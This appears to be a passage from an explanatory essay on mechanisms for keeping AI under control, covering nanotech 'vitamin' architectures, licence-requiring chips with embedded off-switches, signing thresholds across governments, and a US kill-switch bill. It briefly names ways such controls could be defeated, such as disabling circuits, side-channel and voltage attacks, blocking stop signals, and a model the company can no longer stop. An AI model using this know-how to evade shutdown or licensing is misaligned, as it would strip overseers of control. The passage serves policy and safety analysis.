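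Supporters present energy rules as one layer of protection among several. The rules are most useful for huge, visible data centres but would miss a small AI computer that runs on a few solar panels.

### A need for something that nature does not provide

Designers could also give a machine a need it would not otherwise have. In 1999, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop on the risks of machines that build things molecule by molecule. Some people feared that such machines could copy themselves out of control using materials found in nature. Nobody has built one, but the participants wanted to agree on rules beforehand.

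In the fourth version of its guidelines, from 2004, the Foresight Institute says that any self-copying machine should have absolute requirements "available only where deliberately provided", such as an unusual energy source, a component, or instructions from outside. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, calls a design a "vitamin architecture" when the machine needs an exotic fuel or substance that does not exist in nature. In a related design, the "broadcast architecture", the machine stores no instructions and receives them in encrypted form. Freitas and Merkle think this would almost eliminate the chance of the machine copying itself outside a controlled setting.

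The 2004 guidelines are also meant to prevent adaptation. The machine would store its design in a code in which any copying error scrambled the whole design, so a mutation could not produce a working machine that no longer needed the fuel.

In theory, this comes close to meeting all six conditions. The bacteria that need an artificial amino acid have since shown that the principle can work in living cells. Storage remains a weakness, because a machine with a large tank of the fuel could travel a long way before running out.

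The guidelines bind only people who choose to follow them. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls, and that a 99.99% effective ban still leaves the 0.01% who ignore it. Overly strict rules might also drive research underground or give an advantage to countries that ignore them.

Jacobstein replies that honest manufacturers would lose little, because they do not need machines that copy themselves. A factory of specialised machines could make the same products, and none of those machines would work if removed from the factory. Jacobstein also wants monitoring and defences against people who break the rules. This alternative to self-copying machines is a good reason not to build them without an artificial dependence, but it does not guarantee that nobody will.

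The idea is harder to apply to an ordinary robot's energy supply. Electricity is the same whatever its source, so a robot designed for one special fuel could probably run on a normal battery after some rewiring. Making the robot depend on an artificial component is more promising, particularly if the component is as hard to make as a chip. A designer can also make a chip depend on information that only certain people can supply.

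### Chips that need a licence to run

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a licence, which is a code that permits a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, which would let it pause AI development on chips it had already allowed companies to buy.

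Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, which work as follows:

1. A circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computing.
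4. The allowance falls with every operation. At zero, the circuit stops an essential part of the chip.

An old licence doesn't work because the random number changes each time. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging neighbouring parts of the chip. Even 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's transistors.

Like Galaxy 15's timer, this design does not rely on a stop signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such a signal.

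In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This would make a power cut much more effective, because the chips could not resume work without new licences from the authority, even after the electricity came back. A stored copy of an AI model could not start again on the same machines without those licences.

Chipmakers would have to redesign their products. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Until then, older chips would run without licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests a quicker version that a software update could add to some existing chips within a year, but someone with physical access to the chip could defeat it more easily.

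Security is also uncertain. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect a circuit against an attacker who studies its power use or disturbs its voltage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that improving a security feature inside an AI chip may require delaying or changing the whole chip, which its maker has a commercial reason to avoid. It suggests putting security features on separate hardware instead.

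Honest users could lose the use of their computers by accident. A fire that destroyed the authority's only copy of the key would permanently stop every chip, and a network failure would stop chips one by one as their licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping copies of the key in several places, making licences last for days, and sending new ones by satellite or on a physical storage device when the usual connection fails. As with the timer, there is a tradeoff, because longer licences protect users from outages but also let chips run longer after the authority stops renewing them.

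Abuse by the authority is the hardest problem. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a competitor, or an entire country's AI industry during a trade dispute. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist for this reason, especially because the United States has so much influence over chip-making.

Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the power to license chips among several governments, but how easily a chip can be shut down depends on how many of them must sign. If five governments can sign and a chip needs all five signatures, any one of them can shut it down by refusing. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse, so a single government can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring three signatures is a compromise, because three governments have to agree either to run the chip or to stop it.

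Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights" for computing, under which chips could always do some work without a licence. For example, a hospital might keep running an approved model, and anyone could use a small group of chips. The authority would then have much less power over ordinary users. But because these rights would be permanent, the authority could not reliably correct a mistake in them. If an approved model later proved dangerous, the chips would go on running it.

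A simpler approach is to order the company to stop its model. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This needs no new chips and would work if the company was unwilling to stop its model, but not if the company could no longer stop it.
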